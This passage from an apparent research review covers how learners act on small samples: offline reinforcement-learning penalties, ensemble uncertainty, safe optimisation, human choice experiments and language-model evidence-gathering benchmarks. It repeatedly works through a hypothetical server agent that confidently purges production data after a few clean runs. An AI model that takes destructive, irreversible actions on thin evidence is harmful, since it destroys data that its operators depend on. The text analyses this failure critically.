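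In a simulated helicopter task, no two situations were identical, so the researchers counted similar ones as fractions of a trial. Requiring a count of just 1 was enough to improve on the old policy's average result, but improving the worst 10% of runs required a count of at least 8. With this method, three test purges in a situation "half similar" to production would count as 1.5 trials.

The old policy also has to be good enough to fall back on. When Laroche and colleagues started from a poor policy, ordinary reinforcement learning performed better and more safely than SPIBB on small datasets.

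### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ideas from those algorithms. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, adapted MOPO's penalty for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. They trained five prediction networks on top of a shared one and used the variance between the five networks' predictions as *u*.

With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model but failed badly outside it, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. A λ of 1 worked, but at 2 or more the robot often stood still. Laroche and colleagues had found an even narrower range for a similar penalty in their grid: 0.002 made no difference, 0.003 worked very well on average, and 0.004 made the agent stay where it had plenty of data and ignore the goal.

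Li and colleagues then trained a walking policy on about an hour of data from the real robot (180,000 recorded steps) and ran it on the robot without using a physics simulator. They believe this was the first walking policy trained from recorded data alone with a learned model. However, the data came from an expert policy and included no falls, so the model could not learn about falling from it. The penalty worked by keeping the robot close to what the expert had done.

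### Can Bayesian averaging replace pessimism?

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) object to making such penalties a general rule. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two slot machines but has data only on the first, which pays out half the time. An agent that is pessimistic enough plays the first machine forever, however often the second would pay out. A Bayesian agent considers many possible payout rates for the second machine, tries it a few times, and then stays with whichever machine seems better.

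If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the pessimist gives up an average of 40 payouts over 100 plays. If it pays out only 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent loses an average of two payouts by trying it five times.

For harder tasks, Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, which trains 100 models on the same record and treats them as equally likely versions of the world. It picks one model for each imagined run and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across all of them. The policy can use early observations in the real environment to adapt. Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with other methods on 33 sets of simulated robot data.

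| Simulated task | Datasets | NEUBAY's average score | Best conservative method that learns a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's average is lower in every row, but it set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It did best where theory predicted, ranking among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 from middling policies with fairly varied behaviour. It was among the best on only 3 of 15 narrower datasets, which contained little unusual data.

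Ni and colleagues also added penalties to NEUBAY. On the first set of walking tasks, a mild penalty left the average score almost unchanged at 80.4, while the strongest reduced it to 57.4. On one of those datasets, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best strength differed between datasets, so no fixed rule about whether to penalise works well for all of them.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) provides evidence in favor of uncertainty penalties. It compares two policies that use the same Bayesian estimates: one picks the action with the highest average estimate, and the other subtracts 0.75 standard deviations from each average before choosing. The cautious policy did better at all five sample sizes. With the least data, it chose a poorly covered action 23% of the time, compared with 49% for the other policy. An uncertainty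 penalty should matter less as data accumulates, and the cautious policy's advantage did shrink, from 0.053 with the least data to 0.004 with the most.

Other researchers take positions in between. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids pessimism because it may prevent a policy from generalising. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) keeps a range of possible models and makes the degree of pessimism adjustable. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains several policies with different degrees of caution and chooses among them based on the state.

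The slot machine example depends on each trial risking little. A bad play loses one payout, but a bad purge loses 500 hours. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings where the agent can adapt after deployment, and say that penalties can be restored where safety is critical. A Bayesian agent can still be cautious. The server agent with the 90% prior declined to purge after three clean runs simply because it averaged over possible outcomes, including one in which the data disappeared. But if none of NEUBAY's 100 models predicts a loss, the average won't include one.

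### When the models agree and are wrong

Suppose the server agent trains 100 models on a purge log that doesn't record that the disks were read-only. Every model predicts that the data will survive a purge, so a penalty based on disagreement between the models is close to zero, and the agent confidently purges the production server.

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports a similar failure in a simulated robot task. A pusher moves a T-shaped block across a floor, and three models predict what the camera will see next. The researchers ran the same movements with and without a change to the environment, 200 times for each kind of change. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement between the models fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went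 off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which had no effect on the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any change to the physics did.

All the models made little use of the block's motion. Each received three successive images, which showed how the block was moving, but removing the motion from those images changed the prediction error by only a few percent. All the training data came from a floor with the same friction, where the current image and the pusher's action almost determined what came next. Using the block's motion would have barely improved the models' predictions, so they didn't learn to use it and couldn't detect when it changed. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied set of models wouldn't help unless some of them used the motion.

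Their test covers one task and three lightly trained models, although the fully trained public version also ignored the motion. They don't claim that MOPO and MOReL fail, since those methods use simpler descriptions of the state than camera images.

Other evidence supports using ensemble disagreement to measure uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' robot, disagreement closely tracked the prediction error. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off* cites studies in which ensembles gave better-calibrated estimates than the alternatives, and *UNIQ* adds that the scale of disagreement varies between tasks and needs separate calibration. Khan and Šiljak themselves found that, in an unchanged environment, disagreement was a fair guide to which one-step predictions would be worst, with a rank correlation of 0.56. The correlation fell to 0.22 by 15 imagined steps.

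*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in another kind of model that learns from images. The model's long imagined runs drifted towards familiar situations, where disagreement was low, even as they moved further from what would really have happened.

These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish unfamiliar inputs from changed rules. Disagreement is often a sign that an agent is in a situation unlike its data. But it may give no warning when the situation looks familiar and the same action now has a different effect, as on a slippery floor or after a software update. Khan and Šiljak point out that standard tests of uncertainty mostly use corrupted images or a new city or season, which changes the inputs but not the rules.

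Comparing each prediction with what then happens is more reliable. On the slippery floor, the prediction error roughly doubled. The agent can measure this error only after acting, though, which is soon enough to correct for a sliding block but too late to prevent a purge.

### What the simulated benchmarks leave out

The standard benchmarks for offline learning also allow tuning in the test environment. Ni and colleagues adjusted two settings for each dataset according to how well the finished policy performed there, and reported the best result. Their competitors did the same. An agent needs an evidence threshold largely because it can't try out its policies on the production server in this way.

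The learner also knows in advance which states end an episode, such as a fall, but the server agent has no list of disastrous states. A simulated robot that falls loses some points and starts again.

The tests also include too few episodes to reveal rare failures. On the first set of walking tasks, Ni and colleagues ran 120 test episodes per dataset. Even if a policy had never fallen, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.5%, about twelve times the break-even rate for the purge. An average score gives even less information about rare disasters, so Laroche and colleagues' figures for the worst 1% of runs are useful.

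### Expanding from what is known to be safe

An agent that must experiment on real equipment can start from settings it knows to be safe and move outwards. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is the best-known algorithm of this kind. It tests a new setting only if the lower end of the confidence range for the result is above the minimum safe value.

Suppose a heater must stay below 100 degrees, and an engineer knows that each step on its dial adds at most 4 degrees. At setting 40 the heater reaches 80 degrees, so every setting up to 44 is safe. The engineer tries 44 and measures 86 degrees, which shows that every setting up to 47 is safe. At 47 the heater reaches 92 degrees, so 48 is safe as well. Each test extends the known safe range without risking crossing the limit.

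This method can test settings beyond the points where an action has already succeeded, whereas the planners' numeric rule allows the action only between those points. It can do so only because it assumes that a step adds at most 4 degrees. If a step can actually add 8, the first test the method considers safe, at 44, could heat the equipment to 112 degrees. The method also can't cross a dangerous range of settings to reach a better one on the far side.

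*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that uses a limit on steepness like this one, and lists uses of safe optimisation on quadrotors, drive systems and walking robots. The original SafeOpt needs a more abstract measure of how sharply the results can vary, which engineers rarely know. Most versions also make assumptions about measurement errors. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) say in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that these assumptions often don't hold in practice.

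In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed limit on steepness with random sampling. Their algorithm generates many possible curves that fit the measurements so far, and takes the highest and lowest values at each setting as its range. A setting counts as safe if its lowest value is above the safety threshold. The algorithm then tries the setting with the widest range among the safe ones that might be the best or that border on untested settings.

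The researchers tested the algorithm on a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to balance upright. The algorithm adjusted two numbers in the controller, with 10,201 possible combinations, starting from one the researchers knew was safe. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its starting position and the rod within 45 degrees of upright. In 20 rounds of testing, the algorithm never broke either limit, and it found settings with much less wobble than the original.

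All 20 tests in this experiment were safe, but the researchers' settings guarantee only that each new test is safe with a probability of at least 90%. If the tests were independent and each had exactly a 90% chance of being safe, all 20 would be safe only 12% of the time. Even if the tests were independent, 20 successes would still leave an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. A stricter guarantee would require more sampled curves and a wider range, so fewer settings would count as safe.

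The guarantee also assumes that the real system behaves like one of the sampled curves. Tokmak and colleagues can include curves with sudden jumps, but someone has to decide beforehand what kinds of jump are plausible, which is harder for a purge than for a pendulum. The server agent could start by purging one expendable directory and work up to larger ones, but a single line in the configuration might still direct the next purge at the customers' data.

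## Experiments on people choosing from small samples

People also have to act on effects they have seen only a few times, and they seldom do any calculations first. Psychologists have measured how much evidence people gather, how confident they become and what they choose. The results matter for artificial agents partly because people set the agents' evidence thresholds and approve their riskier actions.

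### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked psychologists at two professional meetings about sample size. One question described an experiment on 20 people with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. The psychologists estimated how likely a test of ten more people was to give a significant result by itself. Their median estimate was 85%.

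A reasonable answer is 48%. The first experiment had a score of 2.23. If the effect is exactly as large as it seemed, a second experiment with half as many people should have a score of about 2.23/√2, or 1.58, just below the cut-off for significance of 1.645. The second result is therefore slightly more likely to miss the cut-off than to reach it. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

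Another question concerned a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and found one striking result among many comparisons. Most respondents wanted the student to repeat the study, typically with 20 animals. They then had to imagine that the repeat gave an effect in the same direction and two-thirds as large, but not statistically significant. This is about the best result one could expect from 20 animals, yet 30 of 77 respondents, the largest group, advised the student to look for an explanation of the difference between the two sets of animals.

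Tversky and Kahneman's respondents seemed to expect even small samples to closely resemble the population they come from, a belief the two called the law of small numbers. The law of large numbers, a theorem, implies this only for very large random samples. People who expect it of small samples trust early results too much, and when a later result differs, they look for a cause instead of suspecting luck. They therefore rarely notice how much small samples vary, and experience does little to correct the belief.

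Looking for a cause is often right with deterministic software. But if the purge has a timing fault that occurs at random, an agent examining its one failed run will always find something unusual about it, such as the hour or the length of a file name. The agent may then add a useless condition to its action model and trust the command again.

The psychologists were answering hypothetical questions, and Tversky and Kahneman didn't claim that this group was representative. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid participants for good answers and still found the bias. Participants overestimated how often a short series of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, but they also overestimated how far large samples would stray from an even split.

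### Confidence and the amount of evidence

Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports experiments he ran with Dale Griffin, published in 1992, that help explain why people can be both overconfident and underconfident about the same kind of evidence. In one experiment, 16 students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of some spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads.

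Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters, so three heads in three spins are as informative as ten heads in 17.

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability that the coin favours heads | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
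| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

The students responded mostly to the proportion of heads, which Griffin and Tversky call the strength of the evidence, and much less to the number of spins, which they call its weight. In their analysis, strength had nearly six times as much influence as weight, when the two should have had equal influence. Someone who judged commands this way might prefer one that had worked 3 times out of 3 to one that had worked 97 times out of 100. By Laplace's rule, the second is more likely to work next time, with a 96% chance compared with 80% for the first.

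In another experiment relevant to the problem of wrong causes, fifty students estimated the probability that nine heads in 12 spins came from a type of coin that lands heads 60% of the time. When the alternative was a fair coin, the correct probability was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads only 25% of the time, the correct probability rose to 99.8%, but the median answer rose only to 80%. The students mostly judged how well the spins fitted the 60% coin and paid little attention to how well they fitted the alternative.

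An agent that reasoned this way would trust the purge after three clean runs on read-only disks, even though a destructive command would also have passed those runs.

The students also gave too little weight to what they knew beforehand. In one case they learned that a coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads, and then saw five heads and five tails. Those spins are no evidence either way, so the probability should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer was 60%. This mistake is serious for an agent with few observations, because its estimate should depend mostly on its prior.

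Whether people act depends on more than their confidence. In the same report, Tversky and Chip Heath asked people who considered themselves expert in football but not politics, or the reverse, to predict games and election results. They then chose between betting on their own predictions and playing lotteries with the same stated chance of winning. They preferred the lotteries in the field they knew less about, but in their own field they preferred to bet on their predictions, although these were right about 60% of the time and the lotteries would have won about 70%. So people may require less evidence before acting where they feel competent, even if their record there is no better.

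### Choosing after free sampling

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied what people choose when nobody tells them the odds. They gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read a full description of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. These students could press as often as they liked without affecting their pay. When they felt ready, they chose one gamble to play for real money, at two cents a point.

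Each student faced three of the six problems. In the table, the first option in each row has the slightly higher average payoff.

| Option with the higher average | Other option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance to win 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance to win 4 | 25% chance to win 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance to lose 32 | 64% | 28% |
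| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance to lose 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance to win 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance to win 32 | 25% chance to win 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, and significantly so in every problem except the second. In each case, the students who sampled chose as if the rarer outcome mattered less than its probability warranted, which Hertwig and colleagues call underweighting of rare events. The students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes mattered more than they should.

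The third problem resembles the server agent's decision. Sorting the files by hand is a small, certain loss, while the purge usually loses nothing but occasionally a lot. After reading the odds, 36% of the students took the gamble, compared with 72% after sampling.

### Why rare events count for too little

The students drew a median of 15 outcomes, or about seven from each gamble. An event with a 10% chance has a 0.9⁷, or 48%, chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the fifth problem, the median student drew seven times from the risky gamble, and 18 of 25 never saw its prize of 32. If all 25 had drawn seven times, about 12 would be expected to miss it, but half drew seven times or fewer, and luck may have played a part.

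Larger samples also understate rare events more often than they overstate them. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times, they should see an event with a 10% chance twice on average. But about 392 of them will see it once or not at all, 285 will see it twice, and 323 will see it more often. The average is still two because a few people see the event many times.

The outcomes the students saw strongly influenced their choices. In the third problem, all 12 students who saw the loss of 32 less often than its probability implied took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

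A student who never saw the loss of 32 couldn't have known it existed, so ignoring it was not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. But the server agent knows that a purge can destroy data. Its position is closer to that of the participants in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap* (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2020), who knew every possible payoff before they judged a gamble. The difference between description and experience was still about as large as in earlier research.

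Cubitt and colleagues also tested four possible causes separately: unrepresentative samples, a dislike of unknown odds, the form in which people receive the odds, and imperfect memory. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant difference in choices on their own. The researchers also fitted a statistical model of preferences to the same data, and the results indicated that people generally gave rare events too much weight, even after sampling. On this evidence, people seem to ignore rare events because those events are missing from their samples.

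Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, used another way to separate the effect of the sample from the effect of drawing it. One group of students sampled from 12 pairs of gambles, a second read the true odds, and a third read written summaries of the first group's samples. On average, the first group's choices differed from the second's by 18 percentage points, and the third group's differed from the second's by 11. Unrepresentative samples therefore seem to explain more than half of the 18-point gap, but not all of it.

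Recency, a tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight, could explain part of the rest. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, and used each half to predict that the student would choose the gamble with the better average. The later half predicted 75% of the final choices correctly, compared with 59% for the earlier half. Rare events are seldom among the latest outcomes, so recency would make people underweight them even in a long series. But the evidence for recency is mixed. Hertwig and Pleskac cite one later study that failed to reproduce it, and another in which giving people a running record of their draws made no difference to their choices.

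The size of the gap is also uncertain. Cubitt and colleagues cite a 2018 review of many experiments, which confirmed the gap but found that it ranged from very small to very large. A few studies found the reverse.

### A few memories or only the latest one

Too few draws can't explain why people underweight a rare event they have seen several times. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) examine such a case in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*. In an earlier experiment, 246 online workers chose among three buttons for 100 rounds, and after each round the screen showed what every button would have paid. For one group, a safe button always paid 0.6 points, while a risky one paid 1.5 points in 94% of rounds and lost 20 in the rest, for an average of 0.21. Over 100 rounds a participant would see about six of these losses, yet most of the group preferred the risky button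 to the safe one.

To explain this, Erev and colleagues propose that people remember many rounds but base each choice on a small random sample of them. Samples of ten rounds fitted this group's choices best. A random sample of ten rounds contains no loss 54% of the time, and the risky button then looks much better than the safe one.

Spektor and Wulff had proposed a different explanation for the same data in 2021. In their model, a person keeps a single running value *Q* for each button and updates it after every round:

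*Q*(new) = (1 − α) *Q*(old) + α*R*,

where *R* is the latest payoff and α is the weight that the person gives it. If α is 0.9, the latest round has 90% of the weight, the one before has 9%, and older rounds hardly count. If α is close to zero, the value reflects a long history. They estimated that about 32% of the participants had an α of at least 0.85. On this account, the poor choices come mainly from an extremely short-sighted minority.

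Erev and colleagues compared the explanations by fitting both models to each person's choices under some payoffs and predicting that person's choices under others. The random-sample model predicted better for 64% of the participants. It also predicted the effect of recency more accurately. Participants were typically 16 percentage points more likely to choose a button just after it had given the best payoff than at other times. The random-sample model predicted a difference of about 16 points, and the running-value model predicted 41.

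This is fairly good evidence against extreme short-sightedness as the main cause, but it comes from one dataset, and the three researchers had helped to run the original experiment. Both models also underestimated how often people repeated their last choice. Erev and colleagues say that better predictions don't show that people decide by sampling their memories. They expect the model to fail when a pattern is easy to spot, such as a button that pays on every fifth round.

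Under either explanation, many people with 100 observations base their decisions on 20 or fewer. A program can avoid this by counting every run in its log, but an agent that consults only a few of its records could make the same mistake.

### The defence of small samples

Hertwig and Pleskac argue that one advantage of drawing few samples is that it makes choices easier. In the fifth problem, someone who draws seven times from each gamble will often see seven zeros from one and seven threes from the other. The sample averages then differ by 3 points, while the true averages, 3.2 and 3, differ by only 0.2.

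Small samples exaggerate differences in general. The expected value of *D*, the difference between the two sample averages, is the true difference, because errors in the two directions cancel. But a person judging how far apart the options look responds to the size of *D* without its sign, and errors in size don't cancel. The expected size of *D* is therefore at least as large as the true difference, and the excess shrinks as the sample grows. Consistent with this, students in Hertwig and Pleskac's experiment who drew 12 times or fewer found their choices slightly easier than those who drew more.

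An easier choice may still be wrong, so they also calculated how often people would choose the better gamble. They generated 1,000 random pairs of gambles and assumed that a person always picks the one with the better sample average. One draw from each gamble leads to the better choice about 60% of the time, five draws 78% and seven draws 81%. Going from ten draws to 20 adds only two percentage points. If each draw takes time, stopping early can be sensible, just as a further test of the purge may be worth less than the time it takes.

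A short memory can also help when the world changes. An agent that averages over years of purges will be slow to notice that last week's update changed what the command does. Hertwig and Pleskac report that Juslin and Olsson disputed a stronger claim, that small samples help people detect real relationships by making them look stronger. Juslin and Olsson objected that small samples also suggest relationships that don't exist, and that a relationship seen in a large sample is always more likely to be real than one seen in a small sample.

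The figure of 81% depends heavily on which gambles were simulated. These had prizes between 0 and 100, no losses, and chances spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of them included very rare outcomes. Mistakes were also most likely when the two gambles had similar averages, and choosing the worse gamble then makes little difference.

These results reverse when losses are rare and large. Suppose the purge saves one hour but has a 1% chance of losing 500, so that each use loses about four hours on average. Seven test runs will all succeed 93% of the time, and an agent that goes by the sample average will then run the purge, so it makes the right choice only 7% of the time. Going from ten runs to 20 raises its chance of being right from 10% to 18%, a much larger gain than the two points in the simulation. It would need 166 runs to be right 81% of the time.

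Small samples make the choice easy here too. After seven clean runs, the purge appears to gain an hour every time, so the agent sees no reason to keep testing.

### The hot stove effect

Participants in these experiments could sample for free and lost nothing on a bad draw. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about an option by using it, and they stop using what has gone badly. In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

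A new way of clearing the disk might save three hours half the time and waste one hour the other half. It saves one hour per use on average, so every agent should adopt it. If each agent uses the method until its total gain falls below zero and then gives it up for good, half of the agents quit after losing an hour on the first try and never learn that they were unlucky. A few others quit later after a run of bad luck, so about 54% eventually abandon a good method.

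Agents who make the opposite mistake, overestimating a method, correct it by continuing to use the method. If a method gains one hour half the time and wastes three the other half, half the agents will have a good first experience and keep using it, but they will all eventually encounter the losses and stop. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell explains that learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. He extends the theory to learners who choose a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it entirely.

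Denrell and March concluded that people and organisations could seem afraid of risk or resistant to change simply because they learn from experience. Observers usually put this behaviour down to temperament or culture, but a learner with no dislike of risk would also end up avoiding options whose outcomes vary a lot.

A small sample can make an agent too cautious, through the hot stove effect, or too trusting, through underweighting of rare events, depending on how often the bad result occurs. Many agents will see a common, mild bad result early and give up a worthwhile option, but most will never see a rare, severe one and will keep choosing the option that can produce it.

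An agent can counteract the hot stove effect by learning about an option without using it. The screens in the 100-round experiment made this possible by showing what the other buttons would have paid. The server agent could read the logs of machines that still run a command it has given up, or try the command again on a disposable copy of the server. Retrying it in production would be unwise if the first failure had destroyed a database, because one loss of 500 hours cancels the gain from 500 successful purges.

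### From small gambles to consequential plans

The largest prize in the 2004 experiment was worth 64 cents, and people search more when more is at stake. Hertwig and Pleskac report that in one pair of studies, people made a median of 33 draws instead of 11 when the payoffs were about ten times as large. With about 16 draws from each gamble, the chance of missing an event with a 10% probability falls from over a half to under a fifth, but the chance of missing an event with a 1% probability is still 85%.

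For an agent that began 50% sure a command was always safe, the required number of clean runs grew roughly with the square root of the loss. A tenfold larger loss would then require about 3.2 times as many runs, which is close to a threefold increase. One comparison can't establish that people follow this rule, and nobody has tested it with losses as large as that of a company's database.

The experiments also leave out most of what makes a real decision difficult. Each gamble had fixed odds and independent draws, so only luck could mislead the participants. They didn't have to work out whether the button had caused the result, or whether a second button in another room would behave the same way. They also couldn't use what they already knew, because the buttons had no labels or manual and didn't resemble anything familiar. An engineer deciding about a purge has more information than the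 participants had, but can also make more kinds of mistakes.

Small samples often miss rare events, whatever the stakes. Hertwig and colleagues open with a decision about vaccinating children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. Parents could read on a government website that about one child in 14,000 has seizures afterwards. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a case, and so may be less worried about the risk than the parents. The published figures cover far more children than any one doctor treats. Similarly, failure reports from thousands of other servers can give an agent better evidence about a rare fault than its own three runs, if those servers are configured like the one it is about to purge.

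## Experiments on language models: do they gather enough evidence before acting?

A language-model agent on a server often has to decide for itself when it has enough evidence to act. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) uses a puzzle cube to distinguish actions meant to make progress from actions meant to gather evidence. Turning one face changes the puzzle and may bring it closer to the solution, while turning the whole cube over only reveals another side. For the server agent, running the purge is like turning a face, and reading the production configuration is like turning the cube over. Experiments can measure how often models look before they act, and whether they look in the right place.

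### Buying evidence about causes

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a fixed budget to find out what causes an outcome. They could spend it on observations, which show the variables as they naturally occur, or on experiments, which set chosen variables to chosen values and used more of the budget. The variables had random names, so general knowledge didn't help. At the end, each agent named the outcome's direct causes and estimated the size of each effect. The paper tested 13 models from five companies over a total of 6,727 episodes. Effects were linear in 3,802 episodes, meaning that each extra unit of a cause adds the same amount, and nonlinear in the other 2,925.

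Direct causes are easy to confuse with indirect ones. Suppose the purge frees disk space, and free space makes a website faster. Running the purge then speeds up the website, but only indirectly. To discover this, an agent needs a controlled experiment that holds free space constant and changes only whether the purge runs.

Liu and colleagues traced each wrong answer to the first step at which the agent's evidence fell short. Experimental design accounted for 94.4% of the errors they could attribute in the linear tasks and 84.5% in the nonlinear tasks. In these cases, the agent had not tested the variable, had tested it without holding the others fixed, or had used too small a sample. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks with data from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 with data from uncontrolled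 ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made most of the linear errors, with 2,876 against 134 for the next model. The 94.4% figure also does not account for the observations the agents had already collected, which were often enough to identify the causes by regression, a standard method for separating the influences of several variables. Liu and colleagues recalculated the figure, giving agents credit for every regression that would have produced the right answer. The share of errors due to design fell from 94.0% (in the episodes with surviving data) to 31.3%. In 65% of the errors, the agent already had the evidence but did not derive the answer from it. A simple program that ran such regressions found the exact causes in 296 of 300 trials using a fifth of the default budget. Six models with at least the default budget did so in 16 of 48.

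The agents did much better with a larger budget, but mainly because they tested more variables. With 125 times the budget, they found exactly the right causes in 78% of linear tasks, up from 17%, and in 73% of nonlinear tasks, up from 10%. In the linear tasks, they still ran no controlled experiments below the highest budget, and at the highest they ran one in only 15% of episodes. Untested variables caused 90% of errors at the lowest budget and none at the highest, where most of the few remaining errors came from uncontrolled tests. In the nonlinear tasks, the larger budget did lead to more controlled experiments, raising the median from 4 to 14 per episode.

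The agents also chose poor sample sizes. A typical test needed about seven rows of data for an 80% chance of detecting the smallest possible effect. When Liu and colleagues capped each purchase at about that size, the share of exactly right answers rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. Apparently the agents had been buying too many rows for each test, which left them with too few tests. People who believe in the law of small numbers make the opposite mistake of using samples that are too small.

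A written five-step procedure had a similar effect on behaviour. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per episode with the procedure, and found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without any prompting, found them in 100%. But two other models that also ran controlled experiments unprompted reached only 60% and 53%, so running them is not enough by itself to find the exact causes.

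### Tests that could refute a guess

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. Someone who guessed "even numbers rising by two" might propose 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits, but so would any three increasing numbers, which was the true rule. Proposing 1, 2, 3 is more useful because it breaks the guessed rule and still gets a yes. The six people who announced the right rule on their first try had proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for each one that fitted it. For the others, the ratio was 0.24.

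*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a version of this game, counting the same model with and without written reasoning as two. All eleven preferred triples that fitted their current guess, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.72. Within 45 rounds, the least successful model found the rule in 6% of games and the most successful, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 73%.

The researchers then tried two instructions psychologists had developed for people. One was to pick a property of the last triple and try its opposite. The other was to look for two complementary rules at once, so that any triple that broke one rule would fit the other. With these instructions, the six models that reasoned in writing before answering solved 56% of games on average, up from 42% without them. Results for the other models were mixed. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on tests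 it had proposed under the first instruction. Without the instruction, the trained model did better than the original at the number game and at a different task, finding which objects switch on a machine.

Confirming tests are less closely tied to failure than these results suggest. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, a confirming test can also refute a guess that is too broad. An agent that believes the purge is safe everywhere expects the data to survive on a copy of the production server, so a run there is a confirming test, but it is also the test most likely to prove the agent wrong. A run on read-only disks is a confirming test too, but it can't refute any explanation. A test's value therefore depends more on what the rival explanations predict than on what the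 agent expects.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests and decide when to stop. Each player could put any combination of four objects on a machine and see whether it switched on. The player then had to say which objects were the causes, and whether the machine needed all of them or any one. The table shows how often players got both answers right.

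| Player | Machine needs all the causes | Machine needs any one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

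The "all" rule is harder because the first success is more misleading. If the machine switches on with two objects, either might have been enough alone, so the player has to test them separately. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests under the "all" rule and 6.4 under the other rule. Those who solved the "all" version averaged 11.2, which implies that those who failed stopped after about six. GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests in the games it solved. DeepSeek Reasoner solved every game in which one success was strong evidence, but only a third of the games in which it wasn't.

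The adults also did better when they saw the results of tests they had chosen. Under the "all" rule, 69% of them identified the right objects, compared with 45% of people who only watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's, and only 12% succeeded. The study did not test models that saw only the results of others' tests, so it is unclear whether an agent that learns from other machines' logs would lose as much accuracy.

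### Settling on an option too early

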